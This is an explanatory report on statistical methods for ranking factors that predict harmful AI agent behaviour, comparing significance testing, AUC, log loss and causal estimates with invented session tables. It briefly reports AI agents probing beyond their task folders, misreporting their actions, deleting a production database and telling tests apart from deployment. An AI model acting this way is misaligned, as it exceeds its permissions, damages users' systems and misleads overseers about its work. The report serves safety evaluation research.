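# Ranking predictors of harmful AI behaviour: out-of-sample accuracy versus significance testing

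## What does it mean to rank predictors of harmful model behaviour?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use (a shell command, a file edit, an email) and acts on the results. Some sessions end with a deleted database or a message that nobody authorised. To find out how these sessions differ from others, researchers record features of each session, such as the model, the task, the wording of the prompt and the agent's permissions, and look for those associated with harm. Each feature is called a factor, a "candidate risk factor" or a "predictor"; this report uses "factor".

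Ranking predictors of harmful behaviour means ordering them by importance, which can be measured in more than one way. A researcher can use significance testing to rank factors by how strong the evidence is that each one's association with harm differs from zero, or rank them by how much each one improves predictions about sessions not used in the analysis. These two rankings can differ. A developer who wants to reduce harm may need a third ranking, because a factor can accompany harm without causing it.

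### The session table

All of these lists can start from a table with one row per session. The rows below are invented.

| Session | Model | Task | Prompt | Permissions | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Fix a failing test | Plain request | Test database only | No |
| 2 | A | Fix a failing test | "Work independently" | Production credentials | Yes |
| 3 | B | Sort the inbox | Plain request | Read and delete mail | No |
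| 4 | B | Fix a failing test | Plain request | Production credentials | No |

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, produced a table of this kind with 3,600 rows by giving 200 agents, built on nine language models, the same 18 tasks. Their factor was "curiosity", which meant that the agent opened a file in its task folder that the task did not need. Their outcome was "probing", which covers listing or opening things outside the folder, inspecting the machine and trying something that the environment blocks. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) has a far bigger table, drawn from ordinary use. It covers 635,886 sessions of coding agents on the software platform GitHub, with columns for the user, the triggering event, the model and the prompt. The model is missing for 25.3% of sessions, and the published description lists no column for harm, so a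 researcher would have to use the logs to work out which sessions involved harm.

That last column needs care, because mistakes in it carry into every ranking built on it, whichever statistic is used. Task success can't substitute for it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites work by Levy and colleagues on web agents in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved policy violations. Researchers fill the column in different ways. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, used LLM judges, which are language models that read a transcript and label whether a described behaviour occurred (for instance, whether the agent suppressed a particular message). Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used code to inspect the state of the environment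 after each session, because agents misreport what they did. Jiang and Colditz applied fixed rules to the command logs, and a separate language model's labels for probing matched those from the rules on 98.4% of tasks.

### The statistics, on one factor

Suppose the table has 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the harmful behaviour occurs, is 10%. (In Jiang and Colditz's cohort it was 18%, or 641 of 3,600 tasks.) One factor is whether the agent held production credentials, which let it reach the live system and not only a copy. This factor was present in 40 of the 100 harmful sessions and 180 of the 900 harmless ones.

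The odds of harm are the number of harmful sessions divided by the number of harmless ones. They are 40/180, or 0.222, with credentials and 60/720, or 0.083, without. The odds ratio is therefore 2.67, where 1 would mean no association. Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of rates, but the rates here are 18.2% and 7.7%, a ratio of 2.36. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in rates because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both add four percentage points. Changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds. An odds ratio alone doesn't show how common the harm is.

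Logistic regression is the usual way to get odds ratios for several factors at once. It turns a weighted sum of the factors into a probability:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_kx_k))}$$

Each $x$ is the value of a factor (1 for present, 0 for absent), each $c$ is its fitted weight, and $b$ sets the risk when every factor is absent. For credentials alone, $b$ is −2.485 and $c$ is 0.981. Putting in $x = 1$ gives back the 18.2% risk, and $\exp(0.981)$ gives back the odds ratio of 2.67. With more factors in the sum, each odds ratio compares sessions that are alike on the other factors. Jiang and Colditz included the model, the task and how far into the task the session was alongside curiosity, and found that earlier curiosity was associated with 1.96 times the odds of probing. If the risk without earlier curiosity were 10%, the risk with it would be about 18%.

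The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the factor had no association with the outcome and the model's assumptions held. For credentials it is about 0.000009. A simple regression assumes that rows are independent, but the 3,600 tasks are not, because they come from 200 agents. Jiang and Colditz therefore calculated their margins of error in a way that allows for repeated observations of the same agent. The resulting 95% confidence interval for curiosity runs from 1.08 to 3.55, which narrowly excludes 1.

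An association is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05. At that threshold, a researcher who tests 20 columns unrelated to harm should expect one to pass. Wang and colleagues tested many incidents, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests before comparing them with 0.05.

Everything so far describes the 1,000 sessions already collected, whereas prediction concerns new ones. A rule that memorises the serial numbers of the 100 harmful sessions labels all 1,000 correctly but is useless on the next session. Predictors therefore have to be scored on held-out (or out-of-sample) data, meaning cases that played no part in fitting the model or choosing its factors. People tend to forget the requirement about choosing factors. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a researcher who builds a test in which the AI faces a threat of discontinuation,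 sees no misbehaviour, and keeps altering the test until some appears. If she then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall simply because she selected a version in which it happened to be high, so the threat will look influential even if it has no effect.

Setting rows aside wastes data when harmful cases are few, so researchers commonly use cross-validation. They would split the 1,000 sessions into five groups of 200, fit the regression on 800 sessions, score it on the other 200, and repeat until each group has been held out once. Every session then gets a predicted risk from a regression fitted without it.

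This report often uses the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold changes. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) restates Bamber's 1975 result that the area under this curve equals this probability. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every harmful case is ranked above every harmless one.

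For a single yes/no factor that goes with more harm, the AUC needs no curve:

AUC = 0.5 + (share of harmful cases with the factor − share of harmless cases with the factor) / 2

If a fresh batch of sessions has the same proportions as the table, credentials score 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.20)/2 = 0.60. Counting pairs gives the same answer. Pairing each of the 100 harmful sessions with each of the 900 harmless ones gives 90,000 pairs. In 28,800 of them only the harmful session has the factor, and in 50,400 the two sessions tie. Adding half the ties to the 28,800 gives 54,000, which is 60% of the pairs.

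Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome; lower is better. A 10% forecast of harm has a loss of 2.30 if the session turns out harmful and 0.11 if it turns out harmless. Forecasting the base rate of 10% for every session in the example gives a log loss of 0.325. Using the credentials column lowers it to 0.316. A factor's predictive gain is the improvement in a held-out score when the factor is added to a stated baseline model, so the gain here is 0.009.

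The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this as an advantage and describes the AUC as a measure of a feature's *potential* predictive value. The word "potential" matters because the AUC doesn't reflect whether the predicted risks themselves are accurate. Dividing every predicted risk in the example by ten leaves the AUC at 0.60 but worsens the log loss to 0.461, well above the log loss from ignoring the factor.

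### Three things that "matters most" can mean

A second factor in the invented table is whether the prompt included an instruction for the agent to skip confirmations. This instruction appeared in 21 of the sessions, and 12 of those were harmful.

| | Production credentials | Instruction to skip confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions with the factor | 40 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Harmless sessions with the factor | 180 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
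| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 13.5 |
| p-value | 0.000009 | 0.00000001 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.555 |
| Log loss (0.325 with neither factor) | 0.316 | 0.310 |
| Harmful sessions averted by removing the factor, if it is the cause | about 23 | about 10 |

P-values are the suitable measure for judging which association is most surely not zero, and the instruction has the lower p-value. Both factors pass any usual significance threshold, so their order hardly matters for this purpose.

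Which factor best predicts new cases depends on how the predictions are scored. Credentials rank higher by AUC because 88 of the 100 harmful sessions lack the instruction, so most pairs of a harmful and a harmless session are tied on it, but the instruction ranks higher by log loss. A reviewer deciding which flagged sessions to open would also prefer the instruction, since 57% of the sessions it flags are harmful, against 18% for credentials. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes a similar objection to the AUC in medicine: a doctor choosing a treatment needs the probability of illness given the prediction, whereas the ROC curve shows the probability of the prediction given whether the patient is ill. The objection is sound when the decision threshold is known, but a summary across all thresholds is still useful when nobody has settled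 how many false alarms are tolerable. Predicting an outcome is also different from explaining it, as the statistician Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010).

Predictors can also be ranked by how much harm changing them would prevent. If credentials cause the whole difference in risk, removing them would lower the rate of harmful sessions among 220 from 18.2% to 7.7%, averting about 23. Removing the instruction would avert about 10, despite its large odds ratio. But credentials may not cause the whole difference. Agents may hold production credentials mostly in sessions where the live system is already broken, and repairs to a broken live system may go wrong whatever the agent's permissions. Jiang and Colditz likewise estimate that preventing curiosity might prevent about 25% of probing events, with an interval from 5% to 38%, provided that the association is causal.

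Wang and colleagues write the causal quantity as a difference between two probabilities,

$$\Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

where $h$ is the harm, $H$ is the hazard, and $do$ marks that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of observing it. One of their cases is the deletion of a company's production database in July 2025 by a coding agent from the software firm Replit. The report of the incident blamed a database that development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues built two copies of the situation, identical except that the tests in one used the production database and the tests in the other used a temporary one. Agents wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. No sorting of an observational table, in which nobody assigned the factors, could have supplied that comparison without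 further assumptions.

### Who needs the ranking, and for which sessions

Evaluators need a ranking because they cannot test everything. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors with two to eight values each, which gives more than seven million combinations for a single model in a single scenario. They collected just over 600,000 samples across 23 models and 11 scenarios. Developers have a similar problem once an agent is in use. The GitHub sessions of Richards and colleagues average 45.6 tool calls each, too many for people to read through, so a monitoring team has to choose which signals should trigger a closer look. That team needs to know what predicts harmful behaviour, while a colleague who decides which permissions the agent gets needs to know what causes it.

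Regulators choose what to require of developers. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers examine sources of risk beyond capabilities, including a model's propensities (such as its tendency to make things up) and its affordances (roughly, what its setting allows it to do). This duty produces a long list of possible factors, and somebody has to decide which come first. Jiang and Colditz argue that cohorts like theirs would give regulators "rates and comparisons in place of anecdotes". That would be progress, but a rule against something that accompanies harm without causing it would impose a burden without preventing the harm.

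All three groups care about sessions in real deployment, but many of the available tables come from tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. The report explains that benchmarks often fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, and that testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. Models also distinguish tests from real deployment more often than they used to, and when they do, the harm column may differ between the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists benchmarks that narrow this gap among its priorities for AI agents, along with real-time monitoring.

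In an example from Bengio and colleagues, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. A ranking of predictors computed from those benchmarks would place warmth near the bottom. If every model in the dataset had the same tone, warmth could not be ranked at all, because a variable that never varies has no association to measure. Cross-validation would not reveal the omission, because each held-out session would come from the same tests.

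## Why can a good explanation be a poor predictor?

A factor can be a real cause of harmful behaviour without improving forecasts of it, and forecasts sometimes get better when the analyst leaves the factor out. The analyst has to estimate the factor's effect from a limited number of cases, and the error in that estimate can reduce accuracy by more than the factor improves it. Shmueli uses "explanation" to mean testing a causal claim with a statistical model, and "prediction" to mean using a model to forecast new cases.

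### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, sorted data analysts into two cultures. Data modellers, who he estimated were 98% of statisticians, assume a formula for how nature turns inputs into outcomes, such as a logistic regression, then estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat that process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on held-out cases. Breiman objected that the data modellers' conclusions are about the formula, so they may be wrong if the formula is a poor match for nature. The usual checks of fit may not reveal this. When he simulated data with seven input variables, the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

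He also pointed out that many different models can fit about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions usually have almost the same error but imply that different variables are important.

Breiman's main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. A logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients, while forecasting that everyone survives would misclassify 20.6%. Breiman ranked the variables in the usual way, by dividing each coefficient by its standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate), the same ratio used to calculate the p-value. Variables 7 and 11 came top, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time. He then fitted a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and it was wrong 12.3% of the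 time. He ranked each variable by how much the forest's errors increased when he shuffled its values among the patients. Variables 12 and 17 now came top, and a forest using either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time.

The example shows two rankings of the same variables disagreeing, but the evidence is thin, since the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to about eight patients. When Breiman applied the scrambling test to the logistic regression, variables 12 and 17 still missed its top three, so much of the disagreement came from the fitted model rather than the ranking method. Breiman concluded that an analyst should trust a model's list of important variables more when the model predicts better.

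In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, David Cox, the statistician who devised the standard regression model for survival times, accepted that a purely empirical method may be best when new cases closely resemble old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But he added that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if the medical use of X-rays were cut by 10%. Such predictions require some understanding of the underlying process, and Breiman agreed. Bradley Efron replied that prediction alone is only occasionally enough, since most statistical studies ultimately aim to identify causes. He also asked what it means for a variable to be "important", and Breiman conceded that the word had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

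In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychology's focus on causal explanation had produced elaborate theories with little power to forecast behaviour. The case for prediction, as Scholz and Bürkner (2022) summarise it in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, is that a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed or misrepresented part of the process behind the data. Their simulations support choosing models by predictive accuracy only if the candidates are already consistent with the true causal structure.

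### Shmueli's four differences

Shmueli attributes the gap between explaining and predicting to measurement. A theory is about things such as trust or caution, but the data contain only indirect measures of them, such as questionnaire answers. She describes four differences between explaining and predicting that result from this.

The first difference is between causation and association. An explanatory model represents causes, so the analyst has to consider whether the outcome affects the factor, or whether something unmeasured affects both. A predictive model needs only a dependable association, so even missing values can be useful. For example, gaps in a company's financial statements may help to predict fraudulent reporting. In the GitHub logs described earlier, a blank model field might likewise predict harm without causing it.

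An explanatory researcher also builds the model from a theory, and may keep a variable that is not significant because the theory requires it, as medical researchers often do with smoking. A forecaster relies on the data instead. Shmueli's example is the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict users' film ratings. One of the leading teams believed that attributes of the films, such as actors and director, explained some of the users' behaviour, but found that adding them did not improve an already well-tuned model. The users' other ratings presumably contained most of the same information.

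Researchers explain outcomes retrospectively, by testing existing hypotheses on data already collected, but a forecaster can use only information that will be available when the forecast is due. The barrel a wine ages in may help to explain its quality, but a forecaster can't use it while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, the total number of tool calls in a session could help to explain an AI agent's unauthorised action, but that total isn't available to a monitor that has to raise an alarm at the start of the session.

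The last difference, between bias and variance, is the one that allows a true model to lose to a false one.

### Where prediction error comes from

Suppose that the outcome for a new case with features $x$ is $Y = f(x) + \varepsilon$. Here $f(x)$ is the true average outcome for such cases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The analyst fits an estimate $\hat f(x)$ to a sample. Another sample would have given another estimate, and $E\hat f(x)$ is the average estimate over all the samples that could have turned up. The error on the new case then has three parts:

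$$Y - \hat f(x) = \varepsilon + [f(x) - E\hat f(x)] + [E\hat f(x) - \hat f(x)]$$

To get the expected prediction error (EPE), square this and take the average. The products of different parts average to zero, because the noise and the last bracket both average zero and are independent of each other, while the middle bracket is a fixed number. That leaves

$$\text{EPE} = \sigma^2 + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

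The noise term would remain even if the analyst knew $f$ perfectly. Bias is how far the fitted model is wrong on average, for instance because it omits a cause. Variance is how much the fit changes from sample to sample, and it grows with the number of estimated coefficients. A researcher who wants to explain tries to keep bias near zero, because a biased coefficient misstates the effect of a cause. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more.

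### When leaving out a real cause helps

Shmueli's appendix applies this to linear regression. Suppose that the true model has $p$ coefficients, and compare predictions for new cases with the same feature values as the $n$ cases in the sample. The full model has no bias, and its estimation variance, summed over the $n$ cases, is $p\sigma^2$. Each coefficient therefore costs $\sigma^2$, and dropping $q$ causes saves $q\sigma^2$. In exchange the analyst loses whatever those causes contributed, except the part that the retained factors can reproduce through their correlation with the dropped ones. The smaller model predicts better when

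$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2' X_2' (I - H_1) X_2 \beta_2$$

$X_2$ holds the values of the dropped causes and $\beta_2$ holds their true coefficients, so $X_2\beta_2$ is the amount these causes add to the outcome in each case. Multiplying by $I - H_1$ removes the part that the retained factors can reproduce. The right-hand side is the sum of the squares of what remains. Shmueli takes this general result from a 2007 paper by Wu, Harris and McAuley.

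In an invented example, each of 50 agent sessions has a score for the severity of any harm. An increase of one standard deviation in the breadth of permissions adds 0.5 to the score, and the same increase in task length adds 0.4. The two factors have a correlation of 0.8, because long tasks tend to come with broad permissions. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 2, so its variance is 4.

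Dropping task length reduces the total estimation variance by 1 × 4 = 4. Permissions explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in task length, which leaves 36%, so the lost signal is 50 × 0.4² × 0.36 = 2.88. Since 4 is more than 2.88, the regression without task length predicts better, but only slightly. The expected squared error per session falls from 4.24 to 4.22. A ranking by predictive gain would therefore give task length a negative score, although it is a genuine cause.

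Shmueli lists four conditions that help a model that omits real causes predict better than the full model: noisy data, small true effects for the omitted causes, high correlation between the factors, and a small sample or a narrow range in the omitted factors. In the example, reversing any one of these conditions makes the full model predict better.

| Change to the example | Saved by dropping task length | Signal lost | Better predictor |
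|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.88 | Permissions only |
| Noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.88 | Both factors |
| Task length adds 0.6 per unit | 4 | 6.48 | Both factors |
| The factors are uncorrelated | 4 | 8.00 | Both factors |
| There are 100 sessions | 4 | 5.76 | Both factors |
| Task length varies 1.5 times as much | 4 | 6.48 | Both factors |

When the analyst is deciding whether to include a single cause, the inequality means that it should be dropped if its true coefficient is smaller than one standard error of its estimate. For task length, the true coefficient is 0.4 and the standard error is about 0.47. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the estimate would have to be about two standard errors from zero, or roughly 0.95. About one sample in eight will produce an estimate that extreme by chance. In those samples task length is statistically significant, but its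 estimated effect is so exaggerated (or has the wrong sign) that including it makes the predictions worse. This is one way that removing inputs with small but significant coefficients can improve accuracy, a result Shmueli reports from earlier studies.

The smaller regression overstates how much a developer could reduce severity by cutting permissions. It leaves out task length, so the permissions coefficient includes part of task length's effect and averages 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82. If a developer cut permissions by one unit and left the tasks alone, the severity score would fall by only 0.5.

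### Many weak predictors

In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) compared prediction with estimation, which means learning the true relationship behind the noise, and attribution, which means deciding which individual factors are significant. He argued that prediction is the easiest of the three. For example, with 25 draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and a variance of 1, the sample median has 1.57 times the expected squared error of the sample average as an estimate of the mean. As a forecast of the next draw, it has only 1.02 times the error, because nearly all of the error comes from the variation of the draw itself. Predictive accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether an estimate is good.

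Efron compared prediction with attribution using a prostate cancer study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men. He trained a random forest on half of the men, and it misclassified only one of the other 51. He then deleted the gene that the forest ranked as most important and trained a new forest, which made no errors. He kept deleting genes until he had removed all 348 that the first forest had used, and a forest trained on the rest still made no errors. Evidently many genes are weakly associated with the cancer, and many different combinations of them predict it well.

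In data like these, predictive gain is a poor way to judge individual factors. Adding any one gene to a model that already contains the others barely improves its predictions, even if the gene is associated with the disease. Significance testing can still pick out the strongest genes, but a few strong genes may not predict well. When Efron used the lasso, a form of regression that keeps only a small set of predictors, it misclassified 13 of the same 51 men.

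Efron also calculated, for an idealised version of such a study, that if the number of irrelevant genes grows a hundredfold, prediction requires about ten times as many relevant genes, while attribution requires about a hundred times as many. AI logs may resemble the gene data if dozens of prompt features each weakly predict harmful behaviour. This is a conjecture, and it would not apply to a log with one dominant factor.

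### The case for explanation

Defenders of explanation can cite the omitted-cause result, which shows that a less true model can predict better. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan, who concluded in 1991 that researchers cannot infer that a model is "truer" from its higher predictive validity. Navigators, for example, kept using Ptolemy's astronomy long after astronomers had shown that the planets do not circle the Earth.

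A sound theory may also predict individual cases badly because the noise is large. In the earlier invented table of 1,000 sessions, the risk of harm was 18.2% with production credentials and 7.7% without. Suppose these are the true risks and credentials cause the whole difference. An analyst who forecasts the exact risks then has an average squared error of 0.088, against 0.090 for one who forecasts 10% every time. Knowing the full effect of credentials hardly improves the forecast for a single session. It would help much more in forecasting the rate of harm in the next thousand sessions if the developer withdrew the credentials, and that forecast is the fairer test of a causal claim.

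Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, objects to using cross-validation to judge scientific claims because it assumes that the held-out cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases of interest. Kass finds this assumption appropriate in many business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones, where researchers trust results that hold up across different experiments and instruments. The prostate data show the risk of assuming this equivalence. When Efron trained a forest on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it made 12 errors on 51 men instead of one. He suspected that the methods had changed slightly during the study.

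These arguments show that poor prediction of individual cases is weak evidence against a causal claim, but a theory should still be able to predict something. Cox mentioned rational action theory in political science, which, as he understood it, is excellent at explaining the past but has failed to predict real politics. He wouldn't call it useless, but he thought the best test of a theory is whether it can predict in new contexts. This test is stricter than cross-validation, and a causal account of AI misbehaviour should be able to pass it.

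### Reporting both qualities

Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed combining the two aims in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They distinguish studies that estimate the effects of particular factors from studies that forecast outcomes, and also ask whether a study's claims are meant to hold when conditions change. What they call integrative modelling does both by forecasting outcomes in situations nobody has yet observed, including those an intervention would create. Cox wanted this kind of forecast for X-rays, and a developer needs one before changing an agent's permissions.

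Shmueli's own proposal is less demanding. She treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions, and every model has some amount of each. She recommends that researchers decide in advance which one to optimise, but report both. Few researchers in her own field, information systems, had done this. She and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two of the field's leading journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which only seven had built or tested their predictions properly.

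The predictive score is also a benchmark for an explanatory model. If a flexible algorithm predicts much better from the same data, the theory is probably missing a pattern in the data. If the two perform similarly, there may be little left to find without new measurements. For a single factor, the equivalent is to report its estimated effect alongside its predictive gain. In the example above, task length would typically have an estimated effect of about 0.4, with a margin of error of about ±0.95, and a predictive gain of about −0.02 in squared error.

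## Why can a significant factor predict almost nothing?

A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as on how strongly a factor is associated with harm. With enough cases, even a very weak association can be statistically significant, though it hardly helps to forecast the next case. A factor that looks like a good predictor in a small sample may not be significant, and the researcher then can't tell whether it really predicts harm.

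### Two invented factors

Factor A comes from a log of 100,000 agent sessions. Factor B comes from a test of only 200.

| | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 200 |
| Harmful sessions | 1,000 (1%) | 8 (4%) |
| Harmful sessions with the factor | 550 (55%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| Harmless sessions with the factor | 49,500 (50%) | 64 (33.3%) |
| Risk with the factor | 1.10% | 7.2% |
| Risk without the factor | 0.90% | 2.3% |
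| Odds ratio | 1.22 | 3.33 |
| z | 3.15 | 1.70 |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.525 | 0.646 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the AUC | 0.51 to 0.54 | 0.47 to 0.82 |
| In-sample fall in log loss per session | 0.00005 | 0.0068 |

The statistic $z$ is the difference between the share of harmful sessions with the factor and the share of harmless sessions with it, divided by the standard error of that difference:

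$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the two shares, $s$ is the share of all sessions with the factor, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless sessions. This gives 0.05/0.0159, or 3.15, for factor A and 0.292/0.172, or 1.70, for factor B.

A ranking by p-value puts factor A first, although factor A is nearly useless for choosing sessions to inspect. A reviewer who opened 1,000 sessions with factor A would expect to find 11 harmful ones, compared with 10 in 1,000 sessions picked at random. The p-value is low because the log is large. With the same proportions, $z$ would be about 1 (a p-value of 0.32) for 10,000 sessions and about 10 for a million, while the AUC would be 0.525 for both.

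Factor B ranks first by AUC, but the evidence for this is weak. With only eight harmful sessions, the normal approximation behind $z$ is unreliable, so the analyst should use Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often each possible split would occur if the factor and the harm were unrelated. In that case, at least five of the eight harmful sessions would have the factor 9.6% of the time. Including the equally surprising opposite result, in which none has it, raises the p-value to 0.13. The AUC is just as uncertain. It would have been 0.58 with one fewer harmful session having the factor, and 0.71 with one more. The interval in the table includes 0.5 and all of factor A's interval, so factor B could be the worse predictor.

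### How p-values and log loss are linked

Ranking by p-value and ranking by log loss are closer than they may seem. Suppose that an analyst fits a baseline model and then a second model that adds one factor, each time choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. A model's log-likelihood, $\ell$, is the sum of the logarithms that log loss averages, without the change of sign. With $n$ cases, log loss is therefore $L = -\ell/n$. The likelihood-ratio test, a standard way to test whether the added factor is associated with the outcome, uses the statistic

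$$G = 2(\ell_1 - \ell_0) = 2n(L_0 - L_1)$$

where 0 marks the baseline and 1 marks the model with the factor. $G$ is therefore twice the number of cases times the in-sample fall in log loss per case. If the factor has no association with harm and the sample is large, $G$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A larger $G$ means a lower p-value.

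The rankings by p-value and log loss are therefore identical when each factor has one weight and the analyst tests them all on the same rows against the same baseline. In the earlier table of 1,000 sessions, the instruction to skip confirmations had a $G$ of 29.6 and production credentials had 18.5, so the instruction ranked first on both measures. The rows differ for factors A and B. The fall in log loss per session is about 137 times larger for factor B, but factor A has 500 times as many sessions, so its $G$ is 9.9, compared with 2.7 for factor B.

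### When the two rankings disagree

The link holds only for the cases used to fit the model. In-sample log loss never gets worse when the analyst adds a factor, even a useless one. On average a useless factor has a $G$ of 1, and its randomly estimated weight makes forecasts of new cases worse by about the same amount. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for both errors by charging 2 for each of a model's $k$ fitted weights:

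$$\text{AIC} = -2\ell + 2k$$

Lower AIC is better, so an analyst using it adds a one-weight factor when $G$ is more than 2, which is the same as requiring a p-value below about 0.157. This threshold agrees with the earlier result that a real cause should be left out if its true coefficient is smaller than one standard error. Random error adds 1, on average, to the squared ratio of an estimate to its standard error, so a true coefficient of one standard error gives an average $G$ of about 2.

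This is a good argument for significance testing, because it means that a common way of choosing factors for prediction is itself a significance test with a looser threshold. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a review of methods, describes AIC as the usual criterion for comparing every possible subset of factors. For a single factor, testing at 0.05 and using AIC differ only in how much evidence they require. Factor B passes the AIC threshold but not the 0.05 one. Its expected gain on new cases, estimated by AIC, is 0.0018 per session, against 0.00004 for factor A, although the approximation behind AIC is poor with eight harmful cases.

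AIC applies the same penalty to every one-weight factor, so it changes where the list should stop but not the order. A real held-out set can also change the order, because its own random variation may reverse two factors with similar gains.

The agreement also fails for factors with many values. A regression needs eight weights to represent the nine language models in Jiang and Colditz's cohort. If adding those weights gave a $G$ of 12, the in-sample log loss would fall by more than it does for a yes/no factor with a $G$ of 9.9 on the same rows. Eight useless weights would give a $G$ at least that large 15% of the time, so the p-value would be 0.15, against 0.002 for the yes/no factor. Here the p-value is a better guide to prediction than the in-sample log loss, because AIC's penalty for eight weights is 16, which exceeds the $G$ of 12.

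$G$ grows with the number of rows, so missing data can lower a factor's rank. About a quarter of the GitHub sessions lack the model's name. If the model's name and a fully recorded factor each had one weight and reduced log loss equally per session, $G$ would be about a quarter smaller for the model's name. The choice of score can also change the ranking. For example, production credentials ranked above the instruction to skip confirmations when the score was AUC. P-values can be too low when cases are dependent, such as many tasks by one agent.

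A predictor that ranks high on both significance and out-of-sample accuracy can still fail when conditions change. *Size Matters* (Ziliak and McCloskey, 2004) quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who worked as a wartime statistician on alloys for jet engines. The best alloys of the time broke after 10 or 20 hours. Friedman's regression fitted a large body of test data very well and implied that an untried alloy would last about 200 hours. Two alloys made to his specifications broke after about two and three hours. Cross-validation on the old alloys might not have revealed the problem, because the new ones were unlike anything in his data.

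### Testing for an improvement in AUC

Researchers often test a factor twice, first for an association with the outcome and then for an increase in AUC. Commonly, the first result is significant and the second isn't, which seems to show that the factor is real but useless for prediction. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) gives the example of body mass index and high-grade prostate cancer. When body mass index was added to a model with the standard clinical measures, its p-value was 0.001, but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 had a p-value of 0.6.

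The two tests can't both be right about whether the factor improves prediction. In *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2013) proved that a new factor improves prediction if and only if it is associated with the outcome once the existing factors are in the model. In a talk on the result, Pepe applied it to the ROC curve, the spread of predicted risks in the population and some measures of how many people change risk group. If the factor's true coefficient is zero, the true risks are the same with and without it, so adding it can't improve prediction. If the coefficient isn't zero, some cases that the old model treated as equal have different true risks, and separating them improves the ranking.

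Vickers and colleagues ran simulations to find out why the tests disagree. They generated data on 500 patients with one established marker and one new one, repeated this 2,000 times for each setting, and compared the likelihood-ratio test with the DeLong test for a difference between two AUCs. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test wrongly found it significant about 5% of the time, as expected at the 0.05 level, but the DeLong test did so at most 0.6% of the time. When both markers were on average 0.3 standard deviations higher in patients with the outcome, and were otherwise uncorrelated, the likelihood-ratio test detected the new marker in 90.5% of samples and the DeLong test in 35.9%.

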